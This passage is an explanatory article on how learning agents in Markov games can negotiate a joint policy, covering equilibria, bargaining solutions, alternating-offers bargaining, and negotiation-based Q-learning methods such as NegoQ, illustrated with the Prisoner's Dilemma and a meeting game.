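# Negotiation between learning agents as a way to choose a joint policy

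## Joint policies and why separate learning can settle on a bad one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, such as robots in a warehouse, cars on a road, or trading programs in a market. When their rewards differ, as they often do, there may be many combinations of behaviour that no agent has a reason to abandon on its own, and some of these are worse for every agent than others. One way to reach a good combination is to let the agents negotiate. They exchange proposals about what each will do, accept or refuse them, and act on those they accept. Researchers use reinforcement learning to estimate the value of a course of action, and game theory to determine which outcomes are stable or efficient.

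### The Markov game

The usual model is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. Littman (1994) proposed it in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as an alternative to the single-agent view, in which all other agents are a fixed part of the environment. A Markov game has a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent. At every step, the agents see the state s and act at the same time. Their joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n) determines each agent's reward R_i(s, a) and the probability T(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′. The game is general-sum when the agents' rewards are neither identical nor strictly opposed.

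A policy gives the probabilities with which one agent takes its actions in each state or, more generally, after each history of states and actions. A joint policy π does the same for all the agents at once. If the agents randomise separately, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. A joint policy may also correlate their choices, as a traffic light does for drivers. Two functions measure what π is worth to agent i. For policies that depend only on the current state, the definitions that Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give for the general case come down to:

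V_i(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q_i(s, a)

Q_i(s, a) = R_i(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′)

The state value V_i(s) is the return, meaning the discounted sum of rewards, that agent i can expect from state s onwards when everyone follows π. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The joint-action value Q_i(s, a) is the return agent i can expect if the agents first take the joint action a in state s and then follow π. Q_i depends on the whole joint action because the same action by agent i can be worth a lot or nothing, depending on what the others do.

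Two games, each with one state and one step, show most of the problem with separate learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent either cooperates (C) or defects (D). In the meeting game, a version of Battle of the Sexes, two agents want to be in the same place, but agent 1 prefers place A and agent 2 prefers place B. Each cell gives agent 1's reward, then agent 2's.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Agent 2: C | Agent 2: D |
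|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: C | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent 1: D | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

| Meeting game | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1: B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

### Stable outcomes and good outcomes

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, DD, because an agent's return is 1 higher from D than from C whatever the other agent does. The meeting game has three. Two are AA and BB, since an agent that switches while the other stays gets 0. In the third, agent 1 picks A with probability 2/3 and agent 2 picks A with probability 1/4, so each is indifferent between its two actions. They miss each other with probability 7/12 and average 3/4 and 2/3 respectively, less than either would get by meeting at its less favoured place.

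When play runs over several steps, a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that an agent would lose by carrying out. Suppose agent 2 chooses its meeting place first and agent 1 sees the choice. The joint policy "agent 1 goes to A whatever happens, and agent 2 goes to A" is a Nash equilibrium, because agent 2 would drop from 1 to 0 by going to B. But once agent 2 has gone to B, agent 1 gets 0 by keeping to its policy and 1 by following. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats because it has to be a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those it never produces. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium of this example, agent 1 follows agent 2 to either place, and agent 2 goes to B. Ruling out such threats matters for agreements, because many of them depend on what will happen to an agent that breaks them.

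Neither kind of equilibrium is necessarily good for the agents. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change would make one agent better off without making another worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium, DD, is also the only inefficient outcome. Social welfare, the sum of the agents' expected returns, is −2 at CC, −3 when one agent defects, and −4 at DD. In the meeting game, AA and BB are both efficient. Welfare is higher at AA (4, against 3 at BB), but agent 2 does better at BB. If both agents use the same public coin toss to choose between A and B, their expected returns are 2 and 1.5, compared with 1 and 0.75 if each tosses its own coin.

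### What independent learners do

In independent learning, each agent updates its own policy from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. In a simple version, gradient ascent, each agent repeatedly shifts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its expected reward. Let x be the probability that agent 1 takes the first action in the table (C or A), and y the same probability for agent 2. The general formulas in Albrecht and colleagues give the gradient of expected reward that each agent follows.

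In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both slopes are −1 for every x and y. However cooperative the agents are at the start, each lowers its probability of cooperating to zero, and they finish at DD.

In the meeting game the slope is 4y − 1 for agent 1 and 3x − 2 for agent 2. Agent 1 therefore moves towards A as long as agent 2 picks A more than a quarter of the time, while agent 2 moves towards A only if agent 1 picks it more than two thirds of the time. If both start at one half, agent 1 first moves towards A and agent 2 towards B. With very small steps, y falls to about 0.45 before x passes 2/3, then agent 2 starts moving towards A and they end at AA. If they start at x = 0.5 and y = 0.35 instead, they end at BB. When x starts at 0.5, the starting value of y that separates the two outcomes is near 0.39. Which joint policy the agents reach therefore depends on their initial settings, which designers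 usually pick at random.

Learners that switch actions outright, instead of adjusting gradually, may never settle on the same action. Suppose each agent plays the best reply to the other's last choice, and agent 1 starts with A while agent 2 starts with B. Both agents then switch at every step, so their choices never match.

The gradient rule in these calculations assumes that each agent knows its own reward table and the other's current policy. Q-learning requires neither. It keeps a running estimate of the return from each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Albrecht and colleagues report an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes of independent Q-learning with infinitely small steps. For Battle of the Sexes, the model predicts convergence to an equilibrium. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, it predicts convergence only under certain conditions; otherwise play can vary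 chaotically, with average rewards above those of DD. So not every learner settles on DD, but a chaotic process that sometimes cooperates is a poor basis for designing agents.

Independent learning also often works. Albrecht and colleagues tried it on a foraging task in an 11-by-11 grid, where two agents had to collect one item that either could take alone and another that needed both. The independent Q-learners found the best joint policy, and learned faster than a single central learner, which had to explore 36 joint actions in each state, while each independent learner had only 6 actions to explore. The agents' interests largely coincided in this task, and results are worse when interests conflict. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes poor outcomes and a lack of cooperation as the normal result of independent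 optimisation in social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A moving target and too many equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues put this down to two difficulties. One is non-stationarity. The environment that agent i faces includes the other agents, so the transition probabilities it experiences are

T_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) Π_j π_j(a_j | s),

where the sum runs over the other agents' possible actions and the product over the other agents. Whenever another agent updates its policy π_j, T_i changes, although the underlying game has not. The same goes for rewards. Going to A is worth 3y to agent 1 in the meeting game, which is 1.5 while agent 2 still picks at random and nothing once agent 2 has settled on B. Experience gathered earlier describes an agent that no longer exists, and the standard convergence proofs for single-agent learning no longer apply.

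*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts the responses to this problem by sophistication. The simplest algorithms ignore changes in the other agents' behaviour. Others discard old data, prepare for particular types of opponent, or learn models of the other agents, and the most sophisticated reason about how the other agents are reasoning. These methods can help an agent adapt to the others, but they don't specify which joint policy the group should settle on.

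The other difficulty is equilibrium selection. A game may have several equilibria with different returns, and the agents need to arrive at the same one, preferably a good one. They can fail to reach the best equilibrium even when they all prefer it. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both. But early in training, when the other hunter acts at random, hunting stag returns 2 on average and hunting hares returns 2.5. Each learner therefore shifts towards hares, which makes stag an even worse choice for the other.

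A repeated game can have more equilibria than the same game played once. Suppose two agents play an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with discount factor γ, and their policies can depend on past play. "Always defect" is an equilibrium. So is "cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever", provided that γ is at least 1/2. An agent that keeps cooperating gets −1 at every step, for a total of −1/(1 − γ), while one that defects gets 0 once and −2 at every later step, for a total of −2γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the two equilibria are worth −20 and −10 to each agent. Both are subgame-perfect, because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium, which makes the threat to defect credible. Folk theorems generalise this result: if the agents care enough about the future, any feasible combination of returns can be achieved by some equilibrium, as long as each agent gets at least what the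 others could hold it down to. A high γ therefore makes cooperation possible, but does not make separate learners more likely to find it. Learners whose policies depend only on the current state cannot represent the cooperative equilibrium, because this repeated game has just one state.

A designer could avoid both difficulties by training one central policy that chooses every agent's action. But this requires merging the agents' rewards into a single number, and the method of merging determines in advance whose interests prevail. In the meeting game, for example, adding up the rewards sends agent 2 to A every time. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents, from 216 for three agents with six actions each to 7,776 for five. And agents with different owners may have no common trainer.

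### Learning an equilibrium together

Another family of algorithms keeps the agents separate but builds game theory into the learning rule. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning With Unshared Value Functions* (Hu, Gao and An, 2015) gives the general template. In its usual form, each agent stores an estimate of Q_j(s, a) for every agent j, including itself, and repeats the following steps.

1. Treat the estimates Q_1(s, ·), …, Q_n(s, ·) at the current state as the payoff tables of a one-shot game.
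2. Compute an equilibrium of that game and play its own part in it, with an occasional random action for the sake of exploration.
3. Observe the joint action a, all the rewards r_j, and the next state s′.
4. Compute an equilibrium of the one-shot game at s′, and call its value to agent j E_j(s′).
5. Update each estimate: Q_j(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_j(s, a) + α [r_j + γ E_j(s′)], where α is the learning rate.

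With a single agent, E is the highest Q-value at s′ and the procedure is ordinary Q-learning. The algorithms differ in the equilibrium they compute. Nash-Q (Hu and Wellman, 2003, *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*) uses a Nash equilibrium. Correlated-Q uses a correlated equilibrium, a rule that recommends an action to each agent such that no agent gains by departing from its recommendation. Friend-or-foe-Q (Littman, 2001, *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*) requires the other agent to be labeled a friend or a foe. With a friend, it uses the highest value that any joint action offers, and with a foe, the highest value it can guarantee whatever the other agent does.

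Nash-Q and correlated-Q need the other agents' values because an equilibrium depends on everybody's payoffs. Hu and colleagues object that agents may be unable to share their Q-tables, or unwilling to for privacy. The agents also need a common rule for choosing among equilibria. Suppose the Q-values at s′ look like the meeting game, and agent 1 assumes AA while agent 2 assumes BB. Agent 1 then updates towards a future worth 3 and agent 2 towards one worth 2, but no joint action gives them both those returns. When they reach s′, they go to different places and receive nothing. Correlated-Q can avoid this with a rule such as "take the equilibrium with the highest total", as long as everyone applies it to the same tables. Friend-or-foe-Q uses only the agent's own table, but it fails in this game when each agent treats the other as a friend, because agent 1 heads for A and agent 2 for B.

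Nash-Q has been proven to converge only if every one-shot game encountered during learning has a global optimum, where each agent gets its highest possible payoff, or if every one has a saddle point, an equilibrium at which any agent's deviation would benefit the others. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a saddle point, but it is mutual defection (DD). The meeting game satisfies neither condition. Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two grid games, and the one-shot games in both violated the conditions. Learning still converged consistently in the grid game with a single set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the one with three. Reasoning about equilibria did help, since agents were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning.

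No general convergence conditions are known for correlated-Q. In some games, the Q-values do not even hold enough information for any method built on this template. Albrecht and colleagues describe one with two states, in each of which only one agent has a choice. Computing an equilibrium in each state just means picking the larger of two numbers, but the game's only equilibrium in policies that depend on the current state alone requires both agents to randomise. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, a 2021 review, describes most update rules of this sort as ways to compute an equilibrium, because they demand so much coordination, and questions whether self-interested agents would adopt them on their own.

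### What negotiation adds

Negotiation replaces the assumption made by these algorithms with an exchange between the agents. Agents can tell one another which joint actions they would accept without sharing their value tables, which is the idea behind the negotiation-based Q-learning of Hu and colleagues. If there are several equilibria, the agents can choose one together, although a fixed selection rule may work as well when everyone's values are known. To decide whether to meet at A or B, the agents also need a standard for a reasonable deal, such as a bargaining solution, which is a formula that selects one feasible outcome.

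The effect of negotiation depends heavily on whether agreements are binding. The environment enforces a binding agreement, so the agents cannot act against it. Cheap talk consists of messages that bind no one. In a Markov game with cheap talk, each agent's action also includes a message that the others observe and that affects neither rewards nor the next state. Such messages can be enough in the meeting game. If agent 1 announces "I am going to A" and agent 2 believes it, agent 2's best reply is to go to A, and agent 1 does best by going there too. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, cheap talk changes nothing, because D still earns 1 more than C after any promise. A binding agreement lets the agents choose CC there, even though CC is not an equilibrium.

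The outcome also depends on what the agents negotiate over. If they bargain over a single action in the meeting game, one of them has to accept the meeting place it likes less. A plan for several rounds can alternate between A and B, giving average rewards of 2 and 1.5. A whole policy can also specify actions for states that may never come up. With side payments, which transfer reward between agents without changing the total, the agents can always meet at A and have agent 1 give agent 2 a reward of 1 each time, leaving both with 2.

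Designs also differ in when agents negotiate. Agents may negotiate during training, so that their deals affect the values they learn. They may also negotiate once, after training and before play begins, or at every step, when they know the current state but have less time.

A large literature on automated negotiation studies agents that learn to bargain, for instance over a price. Offers are the only moves, the agreed price fixes both sides' payoffs, and play ends when the agents reach a deal or stop negotiating. In a Markov game, the agents negotiate over how to act in an environment that continues after the talks end. They may have to learn what a proposal is worth before they can judge it. If the talks fail, they still have to act in the same environment, and their rewards depend on how each of them behaves without a deal.

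## Deciding which agreement to aim for

In the meeting game, a public coin that lands on A more often helps agent 1 and hurts agent 2, so efficiency alone does not determine how often the agents should meet at A. Game theorists have proposed several formulas for choosing that frequency, and most of them depend on what happens if the agents fail to agree.

### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) represents a negotiation by a feasible set S and a disagreement point d. S contains the vector of returns u = (u_1, …, u_n) for every agreement the agents could reach. In a Markov game, each joint policy gives one such vector, which lists the policy's value to each agent from the starting state. The disagreement point d = (d_1, …, d_n) lists the returns the agents get if negotiation fails. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one vector in S for every pair (S, d).

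The theory usually assumes that S is closed, bounded and convex, and that some feasible outcome is better than d for everyone. Convexity means that any weighted average of two feasible return vectors is also feasible. Murray and Gordon, in *Multi-Robot Negotiation*, make the feasible set convex in Markov games by letting the agents roll a public die at the first step to choose among joint policies. In the meeting game, a public coin that picks AA with probability p and BB otherwise gives agent 1 a return of 1 + 2p and agent 2 a return of 2 − p.

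*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) distinguishes two uses of a bargaining solution. One is to predict what rational bargainers will agree on, which was Nash's purpose. The other is to recommend a deal, as an arbitrator would. A designer mostly wants a recommendation, but if the agents will bargain for themselves, the designer also needs a prediction, because they may not reach the recommended deal.

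### Four solutions

Each of the four best-known solutions maximises a different quantity. Only the utilitarian solution can give an agent i less than d_i.

- Utilitarian: maximise Σ_i u_i.
- Nash: maximise Π_i (u_i − d_i).
- Kalai-Smorodinsky: maximise min_i (u_i − d_i)/(b_i − d_i), where b_i is the most agent i could get from any feasible outcome that leaves nobody below d.
- Egalitarian: maximise min_i (u_i − d_i).

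If agents who fail to agree in the meeting game get nothing, then d = (0, 0) and the most each agent could get is b = (3, 2). Each of the four solutions then gives a different coin.

| Solution | Condition on p | p | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | highest 3 + p | 1 | 3, 1 |
| Nash | highest (1 + 2p)(2 − p) | 3/4 | 2.5, 1.25 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (1 + 2p)/3 = (2 − p)/2 | 4/7 | 2.14, 1.43 |
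| Egalitarian | 1 + 2p = 2 − p | 1/3 | 1.67, 1.67 |

The utilitarian solution gives the highest social welfare, so it suits agents that have a single owner or can share the proceeds through side payments. But it does not depend on d, so it can leave an agent worse off than having no deal. In *A Novel Individually Rational Objective In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2020) give a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent can guarantee itself 0.3. The outcome with the highest total pays 0.1 to the first agent and 1.8 to the second, so the first agent would do better to refuse. Alternating between the two outcomes in which one agent exploits the other would give each agent just over 0.92.

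Nash derived his solution, the product rule, from four axioms that no other rule satisfies together. The outcome must be efficient. If the problem looks the same when the agents swap places, they must get equal returns. Multiplying one agent's rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, must not change the chosen deal. And if the agents would choose one deal from a set of deals, they must still choose it when some of the others become unavailable.

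The meeting game illustrates the proof. Dividing agent 1's returns by 2.5 and agent 2's by 1.25, which the third axiom allows, makes AA worth (1.2, 0.8) and BB worth (0.4, 1.6). Both lie on the line where the returns add up to 2. If every non-negative point on or below that line were feasible, the problem would be symmetric, and efficiency and symmetry together would require choosing (1, 1). That point is feasible in the actual game, so by the fourth axiom it remains the choice when the extra points are removed. Converting back to the original units gives (2.5, 1.25).

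The fourth axiom is controversial. Suppose the agents discover a third meeting place, C, that gives each of them 2. All the old deals are still available, and the agents' best possible returns are still 3 and 2. But the Nash solution moves to (2, 2), so adding a better option lowers agent 1's return from 2.5 to 2. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) gave a different set of four axioms that also single out one solution. They replaced the fourth axiom with monotonicity, which requires that an agent not lose when the feasible set grows without raising the other agents' best possible returns. When place C is added, their solution rises from (2.14, 1.43) to (2.4, 1.6).

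The egalitarian solution has a stronger form of monotonicity: no agent loses when the feasible set grows, even if the best possible returns change. This could matter to agents that keep discovering better joint policies during training, since none of them would have a reason to hide a discovery. The basic formula can leave one agent with a lower return than it could get without hurting the other, so Tossou and colleagues add a tie-break that raises the better-off agent's return as far as possible.

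A more serious drawback, which the utilitarian solution shares, is that the result depends on the units of reward. If agent 2 triples its rewards in the meeting game, the utilitarian choice switches from AA to BB, which now has the higher total. Under the egalitarian rule, agent 2 can get BB by halving its rewards, which makes it look worse off. Neither change affects the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Reward scales in reinforcement learning are often arbitrary because designers adjust them to make training stable. The utilitarian and egalitarian solutions therefore make sense only when someone has made sure that a unit of reward means the same for every agent.

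### Where the disagreement point comes from

If talks fail, the agents might fall back on the mixed equilibrium of the meeting game, which is worth 0.75 to agent 1 and 0.67 to agent 2, rather than get nothing. The Nash solution then maximises (0.25 + 2p)(1.33 − p), which gives a p of about 0.60. The returns move from (2.5, 1.25) to about (2.21, 1.40).

Agent 1 loses from this change even though its fallback rose by more than agent 2's. For any d that a pair of policies can produce in this game, the Nash solution sets

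p = (3 + d_1 − 2d_2)/4.

Agent 2's fallback counts twice as much because agent 1 gains two units along the frontier for every unit agent 2 gives up. The egalitarian solution, which compares raw units, moves the other way, to (1.72, 1.64), while the utilitarian solution stays at AA.

Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that designers usually leave the fallback implicit. In a Markov game, they can specify it in at least three ways.

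One way to choose an agreement is to measure each agent's gain over its maximin value, the highest return it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, Munoz de Cote and Littman compute these values for two agents by solving two zero-sum games, in each of which one agent maximises its return while the other tries to minimise it. They then search for the egalitarian outcome, where both agents gain equally, without listing the feasible set. Combining the agents' rewards into wR_1 + (1 − w)R_2 turns the game into a single-agent problem, whose solution is one point on the frontier. The search starts from the points that are best for each agent, chooses the weight w at which the two points score the same, solves for a new point, and replaces the old point on the same side of the equal-gains line. It repeats these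 steps until it converges on the egalitarian outcome, which the agents carry out by alternating between two joint policies from round to round.

Maximin values can be calculated without predicting the other agent's behavior, but they apply to the case where that agent turns hostile when negotiation fails. An agent without a deal is more likely to pursue its own reward. The difference between these assumptions doesn't matter in the meeting game, because the maximin values happen to equal the returns of the mixed equilibrium.

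Another approach is to train the agents without negotiation and use the returns they reach as d. This is a realistic estimate of what they would get without a deal, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it gives (−2, −2). But in the meeting game, independent learners end up at AA or BB. If they end up at AA, d is (3, 1), no deal can help agent 2 without hurting agent 1, and the Nash solution is AA. The learners' random starting values would then determine the agreement before any negotiation.

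The agents can also agree on a fallback policy in advance. Murray and Gordon assume that the agents have already settled on a subgame-perfect equilibrium to follow if talks fail, and they measure each proposed policy by its value minus the fallback's value. Every agent then knows d, and none has a reason to abandon the fallback when it comes into force. But choosing the fallback is itself a bargaining problem, since a different d leads to a different deal.

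An agent may also be able to walk away and, for example, work with a different partner. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, warn against using the value of this outside option as d. In their model, two agents split a pie worth 1 by taking turns making offers, and an agent that has just refused an offer may leave. Suppose agent 1 offers first, each round of delay shrinks the pie by 10%, and agent 2 can get 0.4 elsewhere. Agent 2 would get 0.47 by bargaining anyway, so it has no reason to leave and the option changes nothing. Setting d to (0, 0.4) in the Nash formula would wrongly give agent 2 a share of 0.7. An outside option matters only if it is worth more than the agent would get by bargaining. If agent 2 could get 0.6 elsewhere, it would get 0.6 in the agreement.

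### Errors and threats

An error in d causes an error in the deal. If a designer overestimates agent 2's fallback in the meeting game by 0.4, the Nash solution lowers p by 0.2, which reduces agent 1's return by 0.4 and raises agent 2's by 0.2. An underestimate can prevent a deal. With d = (0, 0), the Nash solution gives agent 2 a return of 1.25, which agent 2 should refuse if it can get 1.3 without an agreement.

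Learning agents have to estimate both d and the rewards of each joint action, and a tiny error can greatly change the outcome they aim for. Tossou and colleagues describe two games that could fit the same data. The egalitarian outcome is (½ + ε, ½ + ε) in one and (½, 1) in the other. The games' rewards may differ by no more than ε, yet one agent's return differs by almost a half. They measure regret, the reward an agent loses compared with playing the egalitarian solution from the start. In their setting, any algorithm's worst-case regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), whereas √T is typical for a single learner. Their algorithm comes close to this limit, in part by testing uncertain joint actions whenever the maximin estimates are too imprecise.

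Agents may also worsen d on purpose. Binmore and colleagues describe a later model by Nash in which each agent first commits to a policy to follow if talks fail. These policies determine d, and the agents then settle on the Nash solution. By the formula for p, agent 1 wants d_1 − 2d_2 to be as high as possible in the meeting game, and agent 2 wants it as low as possible. Its value is 1 at AA, −3 at BB and 0 when the agents miss each other. Agent 1 therefore threatens to go to A if talks fail, and agent 2 threatens to go to B. The fallback drops from (0.75, 0.67) to (0, 0), which is worse for both, but agent 1's return from the deal rises from 2.21 to 2.5.

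Such threats work only if the agents can bind themselves to carry them out. Otherwise, if talks fail, an agent that expects the other to go to the other's favourite place will follow it there, so a fallback that is itself an equilibrium offers some protection. With learning agents, a designer can accidentally make a threat binding by freezing a fallback policy before the talks start. If a system estimates the disagreement point d from how agents behave in episodes without a deal, an agent that learns across episodes can gain from being destructive in those episodes.

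### Alternating offers

The formulas so far don't describe how agents would reach a deal by themselves. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein proposed a bargaining procedure whose outcome is close to the Nash solution. In it, two agents divide a pie worth 1, and each agent's utility is the share it gets.

1. Agent 1 proposes a split.
2. Agent 2 accepts, which ends the game, or refuses.
3. After a refusal, one period passes, which multiplies the value of every future share by a discount factor δ below 1. Agent 2 then makes a proposal to agent 1.
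4. The agents continue to take turns until one of them accepts. If neither ever does, both get nothing.

Let x be the share that the proposer keeps in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A responder that refuses becomes the proposer one period later, and its share x is then worth δx in today's terms. It will therefore accept δx now and refuse anything less. The proposer has no reason to offer more, so it keeps x = 1 − δx, which gives

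x = 1/(1 + δ).

The agents agree immediately. The proposer gets 0.67 if δ is 0.5, 0.53 if δ is 0.9, and 0.503 if δ is 0.99, so the first proposer's advantage shrinks as the agents become more patient.

This derivation assumes that x has only one possible value. To prove this, let M be the highest and m the lowest share that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A responder who refuses gets at most δM, so a proposer can secure at least 1 − δM, which means m ≥ 1 − δM. A responder who refuses also gets at least δm, so M ≤ 1 − δm. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m), which is possible only if M = m.

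If the discount factors differ and agent 1 goes first, agent 1's share is (1 − δ_2)/(1 − δ_1δ_2), which is 0.71 when δ_1 = 0.9 and δ_2 = 0.8. An agent gets a larger share the more patient it is. In reinforcement learning, designers often choose the discount factor to make training easier, but here that choice would also set the agent's bargaining power. Garrido-Merchán adds that the first proposer's structural advantage does not disappear with training.

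The link with the Nash solution holds for any convex set of deals, not just for splitting a pie. Let u be the pair of returns when agent 1 proposes first and v the pair when agent 2 does. Each proposer offers the other agent exactly what that agent would get by waiting, so v_1 = δu_1 and u_2 = δv_2. Then u_1u_2 = δu_1v_2 = v_1v_2, so the two deals have the same Nash product. They lie on the frontier on either side of the point with the highest product, and as δ approaches 1 they move together, so they must converge to that point.

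Suppose the agents in the meeting game use this procedure to choose p before their first meeting. With δ = 0.9, agent 1 would propose returns of (2.63, 1.18) and agent 2 would propose (2.37, 1.32). The product of the two returns is 3.12 in both proposals, just under the maximum of 3.125 at (2.5, 1.25). With δ = 0.99, the proposals are (2.51, 1.24) and (2.49, 1.26).

Agents that do not mind waiting may still settle to avoid a breakdown in the talks. In this version, each refusal carries a small probability ε that the talks will end and leave the agents with d. The same argument then applies to the gains u_i − d_i, with 1 − ε in place of δ, and the deal approaches the Nash solution relative to d as ε shrinks. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, established the result for both versions, provided the modeller chooses a disagreement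 point that fits the agents' reason to settle. The breakdown version is convenient for artificial agents because the designer can set ε and d directly.

### What learning agents do not satisfy

Nash assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences. Rubinstein's argument also depends on both agents working out what would follow a refusal and relying on each other to do the same.

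Learning agents rarely know each other's values, and at first they do not know their own either. When values are private, an offer also reveals something about the agent that makes it. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues describes models in which an agent with a weak position imitates a strong one. These models can have many equilibria, and in some of them agreement takes a long time even if offers follow each other quickly. Agents that are asked to report their preferences can also misreport them. Under the Nash solution, as Kıbrıs explains, an agent gains by appearing less averse to risk than it is. An agent that values a share y of a pie at √y gets only a third of the pie against an agent with linear utility, but it gets half if its own utility appears linear too.

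Agents that learn by trial and error also approach rational play gradually, if at all. In an experiment in *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one neural network made offers and another decided when to accept, with a discount factor of 0.9. The offering network started by offering about a tenth of the total and moved towards even splits as it learned that these were more likely to be accepted. Rubinstein's formula gives the responder 0.47 of the total when there is no limit on the number of offers, so training moved the offers in the right direction, though the network learned from refusals rather than by looking ahead.

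Agents can seem to play correctly and still be some way from equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a test of counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that shifts towards actions that would have done better in the past. A seller bargained with a buyer whose valuation was private. As theory predicts for these cases, the seller almost never opened with the high price of 150, which only some buyers would accept. But the two sides could still have gained between 4 and 12 in total by changing their strategies.

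The procedure's details also affect which agreements can be equilibrium outcomes. If the agents can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, every division is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. Agents that choose from a short menu of proposals can easily run into this problem. With three agents who must all accept, any division can be an equilibrium outcome once δ is at least 1/2, so protocols for larger groups need extra rules.

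Finally, Rubinstein's agents receive nothing until they agree. In a Markov game, agents may keep acting and collecting rewards between offers, and their choices during that time form another game. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) adds such a game to the periods of disagreement and shows that the model can then have several perfect equilibria. A designer can avoid this complication by pausing the environment during talks and fixing in advance what the agents will do if the talks fail.

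## Negotiating a joint action at every state

Agents can negotiate a joint action at each state, carry it out, observe the next state and negotiate again. They do not need a plan for later states, because their Q-values already estimate the long-run value of each joint action. In ordinary Q-learning, this negotiation replaces the step where each agent picks its action alone.

### Proposals with expected returns

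In *Combining Independent and Joint Learning*, Bianchi and Bazzan (2012) built an early version called negotiation-based Q-learning. At every state, the agents go through four steps.

1. Each agent picks the actions with the highest estimated return. Its choice may cover all the agents, some of them, or only itself.
2. If the choice involves other agents, it sends them a proposal that states the joint action and the expected return.
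3. The agents collect proposals for a set time, called their patience.
4. Each agent takes the option with the highest expected return for itself, which may be to act alone, and tells the others what it will do.

The announcement in the last step lets the other agents update the right entry in their Q-tables. An agent that is about to make a random exploratory move skips the negotiation and only announces the move. Bianchi and Bazzan argue that existing convergence proofs therefore still hold.

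One test of the method used a simplified robot soccer game with two players per team on a 4-by-5 grid. Players could move or pass, and an opponent standing between two teammates intercepted the ball. Against a team that moved at random, negotiating players had a better goal difference than ordinary Q-learners for the first 5,000 games, and after that the two did about equally well. When a negotiating team played a team of Q-learners over 50,000 games, it again led early and then lost its advantage. Negotiation sped up learning here but did not lead to a better final policy.

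Teammates in soccer want the same thing, so the best proposal for one is also the best for the other. In the meeting game, agent 1 would propose AA and agent 2 would propose BB. Each would then pick its own proposal, and they would fail to meet. Agents whose interests conflict need to choose the same proposal, but the last step does not require them to.

### The joint actions that NegoQ accepts

In NegoQ, an algorithm by Hu and colleagues, the agents agree on a single joint action without sharing their Q-values. As in Nash-Q, each agent treats its Q-values at the current state as payoffs in a one-shot game. The agents then look for three kinds of joint action, all deterministic.

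- Pure Nash equilibria are those without randomisation, such as AA and BB in the meeting game.
- An equilibrium-dominating profile gives every agent at least as much as it would get in one particular pure Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, CC is such a profile, because both agents prefer it to DD.
- A non-strict equilibrium-dominating profile gives every agent at least as much as some pure Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium may be a different one for each agent.

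Suppose the meeting game had another joint action that was worth 1.5 to each agent and was not an equilibrium. It would belong to the third kind because it would be better than BB for agent 1 and better than AA for agent 2. The standard is quite low, since a joint action worth 1 to each agent would also qualify, even though AA and BB are both at least as good for both agents.

Without randomisation, the search takes little computation, but the agents can't use the public coins described in the previous section. At any one state of the meeting game, NegoQ can choose AA or BB but can't randomise between them.

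### Yes-or-no questions

The agents find these joint actions by asking one another questions.

1. For every combination of actions the others might take, each agent works out its own best reply and lists the resulting joint action.
2. It asks the others whether each joint action on its list is on theirs too. A single "no" removes it. In every joint action that survives, all the agents are playing best replies, so the survivors are exactly the pure Nash equilibria.
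3. Each agent lists every other joint action that is worth at least as much to it as one of these equilibria. The agents compare these lists in the same way.
4. Each agent sends the others its favourite among all the survivors. The earliest message wins. If two agents send at the same moment, a leader chosen before training can pick a survivor at random.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lists look like this, with agent 1's action first.

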